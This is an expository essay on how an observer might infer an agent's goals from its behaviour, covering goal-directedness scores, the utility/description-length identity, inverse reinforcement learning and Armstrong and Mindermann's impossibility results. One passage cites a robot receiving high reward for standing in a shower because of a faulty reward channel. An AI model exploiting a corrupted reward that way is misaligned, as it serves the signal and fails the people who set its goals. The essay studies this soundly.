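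To calculate the score, a program starts with a guess for β and works out the corresponding policy. It raises β if the real agent obtains more utility than this model and lowers β if the agent obtains less, repeating until the two match. If the observer doesn't know the utility function, she supplies a family of candidates, such as all those that a particular neural network can represent. The program then adjusts the network along with β and reports the highest score it finds. It may miss the best candidate, so the result is only a lower bound.

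Unlike minimum message length, this measure has no penalty for specifying a utility function, so adding candidates can raise the best possible score but never lower it. If the family includes every function of the agent's own actions, any agent that never acts randomly gets the maximum score, because some function rewards whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer choose which variables the goal may depend on, such as positions on a grid. If she leaves out the variable that the agent cares about, a highly goal-directed agent may score close to zero. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, which would be similar to counting the length of the goal's description in the explorer's message.

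They tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and trained an agent to behave optimally each time. Measured against the true reward, the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The scores fell, apart from the slight rise at the end, because larger goals are easier to reach by accident, so reaching them is weaker evidence of trying. When the utility function was treated as unknown, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the best-scoring candidate utility function rewarded only those squares and was narrower than the reward the researchers had given the agent.

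The other experiment replaced the agent's best move with a random one at various rates. At 10 per cent, the agent scored 26.1 with an unknown utility function but only 2.4 against the true reward. At 90 per cent, both scores were below 0.1. The gap at 10 per cent is probably due to the kind of mistake. A noisily rational agent makes fewer mistakes where they would do more harm, but this one made them just as often beside the cliff. If so, an observer can know an agent's goal and still find little sign of it because she misunderstands how the agent makes mistakes.

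MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as highly for the intermediate outcome. So if the explorer's machine serves its builder's purpose solely by making metal discs, it will look at least as directed towards discs as towards that purpose. The explorer would have trouble calculating either score, because the method requires trying other policies in the same environment, and she has only a record of what the machine did.

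### Criticisms and later measures

A low score on a task can reflect a lack of ability or motivation. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these by first estimating an agent's capabilities, then comparing its performance with what it could achieve by using them fully. A goal-directedness score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the agent did no better than chance. For example, an agent that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best. This method helps when the observer has set the task, but it doesn't reveal what the agent wants otherwise.

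In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective, partly because goals come in different degrees of detail. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Minimum message length partly addresses this, because it includes an extra detail only if the detail improves predictions enough to make up for the bits it adds. But if the mouse has only ever met one kind of cheese, the method favors the simpler goal because no observation has tested the others. Rajcic and Søgaard also raise the problem of agents that respond to one another. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, a second mouse has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes that other agents'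 decisions don't affect what an agent stands to gain. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would probably agree, since they call their own probabilities subjective and expect them to vary with the observer's background knowledge.

In an experiment with a language model, the errors left by one pattern contained a second. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked a model to walk to a goal square on a grid. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of these runs, so "it wants to reach the goal square" describes nearly everything it did. But it also picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Jones would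 treat those moves as noise. Brown would add that the key attracts the model, and with enough runs, this addition would save more bits than it took to state. He could call the attraction a second goal or a habit of moving towards keys. If the two phrases predict the same moves and take the same number of bits to state, he can't use message length to choose between them.

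## Is pursuing a goal the same as making the world compressible?

So far the observer has done the compressing, by looking for the shortest account of what an agent did. In John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), the agent does the compressing. He uses the example of building a house, with a code that assigns short strings to states of the world with a finished house on a certain plot and long strings to states without one. Describing the world in this code takes many bits while the timber lies in piles, and fewer once somebody has built the house.

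Wentworth argues that for every agent that maximises expected utility, there is a code in which the agent's efforts shorten the description of the world. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### Deriving the identity

To get a code from a utility function, Wentworth turns the utility function into a probability model, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility. Powers of 2 keep the arithmetic simple:

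P(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z

Here u(x) is the utility of outcome x, and Z is the sum of 2^u over all the outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In the best code for this model, the number of bits needed to describe x is:

L(x) = log₂(1 ÷ P(x)) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Z is the same whatever the agent does, so each extra unit of utility makes the description one bit shorter. The same is true of averages:

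expected length = log₂ Z − expected utility

The action with the highest expected utility is therefore the one with the shortest expected description.

Suppose a builder assigns 0 to a bare plot, 1 to foundations, 2 to walls without a roof and 3 to a finished house. Raising 2 to each of these numbers gives 1, 2, 4 and 8, which add up to 15.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability in the model | Code length in bits |
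|---|---|---|---|
| Bare plot | 0 | 1/15 | 3.9 |
| Foundations | 1 | 2/15 | 2.9 |
| Walls | 2 | 4/15 | 1.9 |
| Finished house | 3 | 8/15 | 0.9 |

The builder has two plans. The cautious one is certain to produce walls, so its expected utility is 2 and its expected length is 1.9 bits. The risky one is equally likely to produce a finished house or leave a bare plot, so its expected utility is 1.5 and its expected length is 2.4 bits. The cautious plan is better on both measures.

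The model represents the kind of world that the optimisation leads towards. Wentworth told one reader that it isn't the agent's own picture of the world. The probabilities in the table aren't forecasts either, so a builder may be certain to finish the house even though the model gives that outcome a probability of only 8/15.

The conversion also works in reverse, because the logarithm of any model's probabilities can serve as a utility function. But each utility function corresponds to many models. Multiplying all the builder's utilities by the same positive number leaves its choices unchanged, so each unit of utility could just as well quadruple the probability. The code lengths would then be 6.4, 4.4, 2.4 and 0.4 bits, and the builder would still choose the cautious plan.

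The exponential construction is older than the post. Ortega and Braun used it in *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) to turn measures of desirability into probabilities. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) describes the arbitrary scale as a conversion factor between utilities and information.

### Entropy and divergence

Wentworth then splits the expected length into two parts. Let Q(x) be the probability that outcome x really occurs, given what the agent does:

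expected length = Σ Q(x) log₂(1 ÷ Q(x)) + Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x) ÷ P(x))

The sum on the left is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits needed because the code was designed for P but the outcomes follow Q. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. (The post swaps P and Q here, as a reader, Leon Lang, noticed.) The risky plan amounts to a coin flip, so it has an entropy of 1 bit and a divergence of 1.4 bits. The cautious plan has zero entropy and a divergence of 1.9 bits.

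If the agent can't change the entropy, it can only reduce the divergence, which means making the world look as much like the model as possible. This is no longer true if the agent can change the entropy. Suppose the builder could make the four outcomes occur exactly as often as they do in the model, leaving a bare plot one time in fifteen. The divergence would be zero, and the average description would take 1.6 bits. If the builder finishes the house every time, the outcomes match the model less well, but the description takes only 0.9 bits.

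Wentworth avoids this problem by describing more of the world. Suppose an agent chooses whether a coin or a die determines some result. If the description always includes both the flip and the roll, its entropy is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, whichever the agent chooses. The target model can treat the added details as equally likely. The larger description keeps the entropy constant, but only by counting randomness the agent doesn't care about.

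### Objections from readers

Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that code lengths can't fall below zero, whereas someone who wants as many paperclips as possible has no best outcome. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before anyone has optimised it. Optimising might shorten the description from 100 bits to 1 in a world with room for ten paperclips, and from 10¹⁰¹ bits to 1 in a world with room for 10¹⁰⁰.

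This works for any finite limit, but without a limit Z can be infinite, which makes every code length infinite too. Wentworth suggested setting a limit, raising it, and tracking only the differences between code lengths. Suppose each paperclip is worth 1 and there is room for a thousand. A world with five paperclips takes about 996 bits to describe, and a world with six takes about 995. Raising the limit to a million adds 999,000 bits to both figures, but the difference is still one bit. The agent's choices therefore stay the same, though it seems odd to call the result a description when it would be infinitely long without a limit.

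Another reader, localdeity, thought the identity was true only in a degenerate sense. They imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and an agent that hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest. It takes 100 bits to name any state and 99.58 to name one the agent likes, so giving the agent everything it wants saves less than half a bit. Wentworth considered this a strength, because such an agent is easy to satisfy and others can usually accommodate it without giving up much.

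localdeity also argued that equal savings can take unequal amounts of work. Suppose a wall has ten rows of ten cubby-holes and somebody has ten heavy rocks to put in them. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. Each accepts a single arrangement, so the saving is the same, but filling the top row takes more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy matters because people could use it elsewhere, so a description of the wider world would include the extra cost. localdeity wasn't persuaded. The identity survives either way, because it relates bits to utility rather than to effort. But an observer who knows how many bits an agent saved shouldn't take that as a measure of how hard it worked.

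Sonata Green asked about someone who wants a wall with as many cubby-holes as possible, to keep pigeons in. Every hole makes the wall more complicated, so this person seems to be making the world harder to describe. Wentworth answered that the code can give smooth walls even longer descriptions. Suppose a thousand intricate designs would please the pigeon keeper equally. A code could use 10 bits for each of them and 20 for a blank wall, so replacing the blank wall with an intricate one would halve the length of the description.

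This answer departs from the ordinary meaning of "compressible". A file compressor would still store a picture of the blank wall in less space than a picture of the intricate one. The intricate wall has the shorter description only in a code designed around the pigeon keeper's goal.

### The overlap with active inference

Wentworth guessed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had probably said all this already, and two readers confirmed that the ideas were very close. In Friston's theory of active inference, agents act to bring about the states that their internal model favours. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, describe these preferences with the same construction, making each state's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the agent can observe the state of the world fully, it minimises a quantity called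 expected free energy:

expected free energy = expected surprise − entropy of future states

Surprise here means log(1/P), so expected surprise is the same thing as expected code length. Subtracting the entropy leaves only the divergence.

This changes the builder's decision. The cautious plan still scores 1.9 bits, but the risky plan falls from 2.4 to 1.4. An active inference agent would therefore take the risk and try to build the house, whereas a utility maximiser would choose the walls. The decision now also depends on the scale of the utilities. If each unit of utility multiplied the probability by eight instead of two, both agents would choose the walls. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as the scale grows without limit, the plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several plans are equally rewarding, the agent picks the one that leaves its future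 states most uncertain.

The theory has several versions. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) proposes an objective for action that is closely related but not identical to expected free energy.

Lang raised a familiar puzzle about such theories. If people only try to make the world predictable, why don't they sit in a dark room where nothing happens? He suggested that they might predict a world they would like and then change the real one to match, though he wasn't sure he believed it. The builder's code shows how this could work. A dark room takes few bits to describe in an ordinary code, but it could take many in the code of someone who wants meals and company.

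### Can we run the identity backwards?

Wentworth presents the identity as a step towards better foundations for theories of agency. He doesn't discuss whether an observer could use it to discover an unknown goal, but we can infer from his derivation that the identity alone isn't enough.

An anonymous reader noted that an agent able to bring about any distribution of outcomes would make the best one certain, and objected that such an agent never has to balance entropy against divergence. This also limits what an observer can learn. If the builder finishes the house every time, the observer learns only that it ranks the house first. The record fits every ranking of the other three outcomes, of which there are six even without ties, and infinitely many ways to assign them numbers.

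She can't identify the builder's utility function by choosing the one that makes the record shortest, because she can make the record as short as she likes by scaling up any function that puts the house first. With utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, each finished house takes 0.9 bits. If the builder cared only about finished houses, valuing them at 10 and everything else at 0, each would take 0.004 bits. But multiplying the original utilities by ten reduces the length to about 0.001 bits without changing any of the builder's choices. She could add the length of the code's description, as minimum message length does, but the identity doesn't determine that length.

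We could write the builder's code only because we already knew what the builder wanted. The observer doesn't know this, so she doesn't have the code. People who build active inference agents have to supply it themselves, as preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that researchers have "largely overlooked" how to specify them.

The observer could instead try to work out the code from how often each outcome occurs. Ortega and Braun prove that if rewards add up across combined events, and more probable events are always more desirable, then an event's reward must be a positive constant times the logarithm of its probability. But an agent's most frequent outcome need not be the one it likes best. A clumsy builder who wants a house but rarely gets beyond the foundations would appear to want foundations. By the same reasoning, a stone would appear to want to stay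 where it is. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* that any system that has settled down can trivially be described as minimising its divergence from a target, if we choose its actual behaviour as the target.

Frequencies are more informative if the observer knows how the goal produced them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, study language models that developers train to produce text with a high reward. If reward were all that counted, the ideal model would produce only the highest-scoring text, just as the builder always finishes the house. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the ideal result is then:

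new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives reply A 20% of the time and reply B 80% of the time, and the trained model gives each 50% of the time. The odds of A against B have quadrupled, so A's reward must be higher than B's by β × ln 4, or about 1.39β. To work this out, the observer needs the original model, the value of β and some assurance that training reached the ideal result, and the explorer has nothing comparable for her alien machine.

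## What can be recovered if we know how well the agent plans?

Suppose the explorer opens up the rover and finds its route planner but not its reward function. She tests the planner and learns that it is perfect, meaning that it picks the moves with the largest total reward for any reward function she gives it.

Ng and Russell studied this version of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. The observer knows the environment, the agent's whole policy and its discount factor γ, the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

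A reward function fits the policy if the rover could never raise its total reward by making a different move and then following the policy as usual. The observer can work out from the policy which cells the rover will visit after any move, so each total is a weighted sum of the cells' rewards, with weights she can calculate. With four possible moves, she compares the chosen move with three others in each of 121 cells, which gives 363 linear inequalities. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that many reward functions usually satisfy them all. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one under which the agent's moves beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that favours simpler reward functions, which are zero in most places. Amin and Singh regard any such rule as a heuristic.

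### What a perfect planner hides

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality. Under that reward every choice is equally good, so the rover might go to the centre every time.

Rescaling the rewards also leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, as it did with the builder's utilities. Adding the same number to every reward makes no difference either, provided that the agent collects rewards for the same length of time whatever it does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore lead to the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

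Other changes alter what the rover seems to care about. Here are two reward functions for a rover that doesn't discount and whose run ends at the centre:

| Move | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| One cell closer to the centre | −1 | 0 |
| Standing still | −1 | −1 |
| One cell further from the centre | −1 | −2 |

The first function describes a rover that wants a short journey, and the second describes one that doesn't mind travelling but dislikes moving away from the centre. From a corner, a direct trip of ten moves earns −10 under the first function and 0 under the second. A trip of twelve moves, with one step in the wrong direction, earns −12 under the first and −2 under the second. Every route is worth 10 more under the second function, so both rank the routes identically.

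This is an example of potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the run ends, and set:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In the table, Φ is minus the number of moves to the centre. The rover loses on leaving a state whatever it gained by entering it, so only the starting point affects the sum. Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping doesn't change which policies are best in any environment.

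### What more experiments can settle

Amin and Singh separate ambiguities that no experiment can remove from those that persist only because the observer has seen too little. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell x. It may value only x, or it may also value a cell y on the way. The observer can rebuild the walls so that x is eleven steps away and y is four. If the agent now goes to y and stays there, y must be worth at least γ⁷ times as much as x, or 48 per cent as much when γ = 0.9.

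They then imagine an experimenter who can make any move lead to any cell. She puts the cells in pairs and lets the rover either stay where it is or jump to the other cell in the pair. Each experiment rules out half the candidates for the best cell, so seven find the best of 121, and seven more find the worst. For every other cell, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best cell and the worst. The odds at which the rover switches show where that cell's reward lies between the best and worst rewards. She can test all the cells at once, and each experiment halves the range in which a cell's reward could lie, so seven locate every reward to within 1 per cent of the gap between best and worst. About 21 experiments therefore recover the whole reward function, apart from its units.

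She still can't rule out a rover that cares about nothing, because it might behave like one that cares about something. Amin and Singh admit that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings. In a more realistic test, an experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid with one cell worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze had an average error of more than 5 on the cell it misjudged most. Amin and Singh report that it was effective to choose further mazes to eliminate as many reward functions as possible.

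### What mistakes reveal

A planner that sometimes errs gives more away, provided that the observer knows how it errs. Under noisy rationality, the probability of a move is:

P(move | cell) = exp(β × Q(move)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(each possible move))

Q(move) is the total reward the agent can expect after making that move, and β is the agent's reliability. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the same idea to whole paths. When each move has only one possible result, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

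If the rover had no goal, it would now choose all its moves equally often, which the observer could check. Doubling the rewards would make its mistakes rarer, so she can also recover the scale of the rewards. But she must know β to do this, because doubling β would have the same effect.

Suppose each step costs the rover 1, β is 1, and it starts in the bottom left corner. It may be heading for the centre, the top left corner or the bottom right corner, and the observer considers these equally likely. A move away from the target leaves two more steps to go than a move towards it, so it is e², or about 7.4, times less likely. The rover moves up and then right:

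| Target | Probability of moving up | Probability of then moving right | Both | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.234 | 61% |
| Top left | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.094 | 24% |
| Bottom right | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.056 | 15% |

The calculation is easy because the observer has only three targets to consider. If she allows every possible reward function, even a perfect record of the rover's choices leaves many of them standing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that chooses by nearly the same formula, because it values keeping its choices varied. They prove that these reward functions, and no others, fit its policy:

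reward(state, action) = (1/β) × ln P(action | state) + v(state) − γ × expected v(next state)

Here v can be any function of the state. With four moves in each of 121 cells, the rover has 484 unknown rewards. Its policy supplies only three independent numbers per cell, or 363, which leaves 121 free. The observer can't tell whether the rover steps onto a cell because it likes that cell or because of where it can go next.

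We can usually recover the reward by also watching the agent in a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that behavior in two environments determines the reward up to a constant if the environments have the same rewards but sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the environments are too alike for this to work if shaping the reward with one potential in the first and another in the second produces the same new reward function. For rewards built from known features, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test that a computer can run to check whether any two environments differ enough.

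This seems to conflict with the theorem that shaping changes nothing in any environment. The results differ because the rewards depend on different things. Suppose a wall stands between the rover and the centre, so that the rover has to step away from the centre to get round. If the second reward function in the earlier table depends on the direction in which the rover tries to move, pushing against the wall carries no penalty, and the rover will push forever. A rover with the first function will go round. But if both functions depend on the actual change of position, pushing counts as standing still, so both rovers go round, and we couldn't tell them apart under any arrangement of walls.

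If the reward depends only on the cell, a single environment can be enough, but this can depend on whether the rover is able to stand still. Suppose the grid is coloured like a chessboard and the rover has to change cell at every step, forever. At γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every white cell and subtracting 10 from every black one doesn't affect its choices, because each gain of 9 is followed one step later by a loss of 10, which is worth 9 at the time of the gain. If the rover can also stand still, the same change can affect its choices, and Cao and colleagues' result implies that its exact policy fixes the cells' rewards up to a constant.

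Some of the remaining ambiguity may be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the reward functions that a source of data can't distinguish with those that a given use doesn't need to distinguish. Someone who wants to build a second rover for the same grid can use either function in the table. But the rover's behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for moves that are impossible there, such as passing through a wall. If somebody later removes the wall, two functions that led to the same routes before may lead to different ones.

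### Reading a goal from part of a plan

The observer may have only a few steps of a plan, perhaps from a torn work order. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed in 2010 how to use them with an ordinary planning program. For each candidate goal, the program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed steps and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The probability of the observations is then:

P(observations | goal) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × (cost with them − cost without them)))

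Suppose somebody glimpses the rover in the bottom row, five columns to the right of its starting corner. If it is going to the centre, the shortest route takes ten moves whether or not it passes through that cell, so the probability that it passes through is 0.5. If it is going to the bottom right corner, avoiding the cell would take twelve moves instead of ten, and the probability is 0.88 when β is 1. If it is going to the top left corner, passing through the cell takes twenty moves instead of ten, and the probability is about 5 in 100,000. If the goals were equally likely before the sighting, the bottom right corner now has a probability of 64 per cent and the centre 36 per cent.

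The cell lies on a shortest route to each of the two likely targets, but only a rover bound for the corner would have had to take a longer route to avoid it. We couldn't tell from the farmer's sowing whether the goal was to eat the crop or sell it, because both require sowing.

People seem to reason about one another in a similar way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze. The participants were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal marked A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went round a wall that had a gap, they rated B less likely than when the wall was solid, apparently because an alien heading for B would have used the gap.

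Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. Three apply Bayes' rule to a noisily rational planner but make different assumptions about its goals. If a woman stops in the street, turns and runs back the way she came, one model would explain this as an erratic route to a fixed goal, another as a change of mind, and the third as the end of an errand on the way to somewhere else. The fourth model is a shortcut that treats whatever the dot last moved towards as its goal.

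In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys by the same alien, then predicted whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and the participants' answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

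| Assumption about the alien | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The shortcut did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, so those results are weak evidence that people work backwards from a plan. The third experiment is better evidence. If an alien made the same detour from several starting points, people expected it to make that detour again, and only the model that allowed for stops on the way predicted this expectation well.

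These correlations measure agreement with other people, not accuracy about aliens. The participants also had a lot of help, since the researchers told them that the dots were intelligent and, in the first two experiments, marked the possible goals. In the second experiment, the researchers also told them that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. The models then fitted best with a lower β, perhaps because the participants expected more mistakes.

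### When the model of the planner is slightly wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that psychology and machine learning can improve models of how people plan, but that a perfect model is unrealistic. It therefore matters whether a nearly correct model is enough to infer a nearly correct reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far an agent's behaviour can depart from each of three standard models (perfect planning and two forms of noisy rationality) before the inferences go wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very mild error in the model of the agent can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's finding that the two errors can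 stay in proportion depends on further assumptions about the person.

This can happen with Cao and colleagues' formula because it contains the logarithm of each action's probability. Suppose the rover's planner would choose to reverse once in a million moves, but a worn motor makes it roll backwards once in a thousand. An observer who doesn't know about the motor will mistake these slips for choices. With β at 1 and v unchanged, she will overestimate the reward for reversing by ln 1,000, or 6.9. The motor affects only one move in a thousand, but the error is about as large as the cost of seven steps.

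*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves limits on how wrong the recovered reward can be when the observer has only a finite record of a noisily rational agent's behavior. A longer record reduces this error, but she wouldn't learn about the worn motor from it.

### Can choices refute a planner?

Economists have a test that can sometimes show an observer that her model is wrong. Suppose a shopper spends 10 pounds a week on tea and coffee. In the first week, tea costs 1 pound a packet and coffee costs 2, and she buys two packets of tea and four of coffee. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys four packets of tea and two of coffee. Each week, she could have bought the other week's basket for 8 pounds. If she always prefers having more, her first choice shows that she likes the first basket better than the second, but her second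 choice shows the opposite.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of prices and purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, including longer chains of them, then some utility function that rises with every good makes each purchase the best the shopper could afford. No such function exists if the list does contain one.

The test works only if the observer knows the prices and the budget, which show which baskets the shopper could have bought but turned down. If her income rose each week while prices stayed the same, and she spent all of it, no two purchases could contradict each other, because she could not have afforded the later basket in the earlier week. The observer also has to assume that the shopper prefers more to less. Otherwise, indifference to everything would explain any list of purchases, just as a reward of zero everywhere would explain any path the rover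 takes.

The observer must also assume that the shopper's tastes stay the same and depend only on the goods. The purchases of tea and coffee make sense if the shopper enjoys buying whatever is expensive, or if her tastes changed between the two weeks. The contradiction shows that at least one of the observer's assumptions is false, but it doesn't show whether the shopper made a mistake or wanted something the observer had ruled out.

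## Does the simplest explanation reveal the goal when competence is unknown?

An observer who knows how the rover plans can infer its reward function from its route. If she has no idea how it plans, she has to infer its planner and its reward function together, because the rover may be clever, stupid or perverse.

Armstrong and Mindermann study this problem assuming the observer has the best possible data. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy π, and only has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. A planner is any function from reward functions to policies, and a reward function can give each move in each state any number between −1 and 1.

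### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. If the rover always travels to the centre, someone can claim that its goal is to reach the top left corner, but that its planner is so bad that it sends the rover to the centre whatever the goal, and nothing the rover does could refute this claim.

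The policy says little about the planner either. It rules out only those planners that would never produce it under any reward function.

This problem is worse than the ordinary ambiguity of rewards, such as the fact that doubling them all doesn't change what the agent does. An observer who knows that an agent plans perfectly can remove much of that ordinary ambiguity by watching it in more environments, but this may not help if she doesn't know how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann compare her problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some extra assumption.

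### What a wrong guess can cost

Someone who wanted to help the rover couldn't choose a cautious course that does fairly well whatever the rover wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which deals with AI systems whose reward signals may be faulty. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether it should stay in the shower or bake cakes.

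The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Suppose the helper must decide where to keep the rover for ten hours. Either each hour at the centre is worth 1 and each hour in a corner 0, or the reverse, and both fit everything she has seen. If she keeps it at the centre throughout, her regret is either 0 or 10. If she splits the time equally between the centre and a corner, it is 5 in both cases.

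Let M and m be the highest and lowest rewards possible under one reward function, and let G be the helper's reward under it. Her regret is M − G under that function and G − m under its negative. These add up to M − m, the worst possible regret, so at least one of them is half of that or more. No policy can therefore guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible.

One conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft thought this part contained little new, because an unknown planner plays the same role as an unknown fault in the signal. The reviewer advised them to emphasise their results on simplicity instead.

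Theorems like this are common in machine learning, where they are known as "no free lunch" theorems. No learning method is reliable without assumptions, so researchers usually favour simple hypotheses. That approach looks promising here too, because the hypothesis that a rover wants to reach the corner but always ends up at the centre seems needlessly complicated.

### Three empty explanations of the rover

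Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate decompositions, which reproduce the behaviour perfectly but say nothing informative about what the agent wants. For the rover, they are:

| Planner | Reward function | What the rover wants |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its list of 121 moves, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Makes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move on the list, 0 for any other | To make exactly the moves it makes |
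| Makes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move on the list, 0 for any other | To make any move except the one it makes |

Suppose the list gives "up" for the bottom left corner. The greedy planner, which takes the highest immediate reward, moves up because its reward for that move is 1 and its reward for any other move is 0. The anti-greedy planner also moves up, because its reward for that move is −1, the lowest available. None of the three explanations refers to the centre.

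The other explanations need not take many more bits than the sensible one. Writing out the list of moves takes about 240 bits, whereas naming the centre takes 7, but the shortest program can calculate the list instead of storing it.

Start with any decomposition (p, R) that fits the rover, and extend its program as follows:

1. Run p on R, which gives the policy π.
2. Turn π into a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π.
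3. Put a reward function of zero next to it.

These steps are short pieces of code, and they are the same for every agent. If they take c bits, then:

K(planner that ignores rewards, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity. The inequality holds for every decomposition that fits, including the shortest, so the empty explanation is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. The same argument works for the greedy planner. The program turns π into a reward function that gives 1 for moves that match it, then adds a planner that is little more than a loop that finds the largest reward. For the anti-greedy version, the program negates the rewards and the planner finds the smallest.

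The program for an empty explanation can therefore contain the sentence "it goes to the centre by a shortest path", compute the moves from it, and then discard the goal. Orseau and colleagues found that a device could contain a planner in the same way.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these operations, along with reversing both halves of a decomposition, never add more than c bits. They call it "reasonable" if c seems intuitively low, which excludes languages rigged to favour one explanation but sets no definite limit on c. A reviewer of the draft objected that c could be large. The result would then be weak, because the empty explanations would be among a very large number of fairly short ones.

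An explanation that is close to the shortest can still be much less probable than the shortest. If an observer halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit, a difference of 20 bits makes it about a million times less probable. So if the sensible explanation were the shortest and the empty ones were each 20 bits longer, the observer would strongly favor the sensible one over them. To show that simplicity leads the observer to an empty explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that the sensible explanation is longer.

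### A goal and its opposite

They don't need that claim for their result about reversed rewards. Take the true decomposition (p, R). Change the sign of every reward to get −R, and let −p be the planner that reverses whatever rewards it is given and then does what p would do. The reversals cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

One explanation of the rover's behaviour gives the centre a reward of 1 and has the rover seek the highest total, while the other gives the centre −1 and has the rover seek the lowest. The two programs differ by a minus sign and by the choice of "highest" or "lowest". Reversing an explanation twice restores the original, so neither version can be more than c bits longer than the other. Simplicity therefore gives the observer little reason to prefer either, and any small preference may come from the programming language she chose.

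A helper who wrongly chose the reversed reward and maximised it would do as badly as she could by the true reward.

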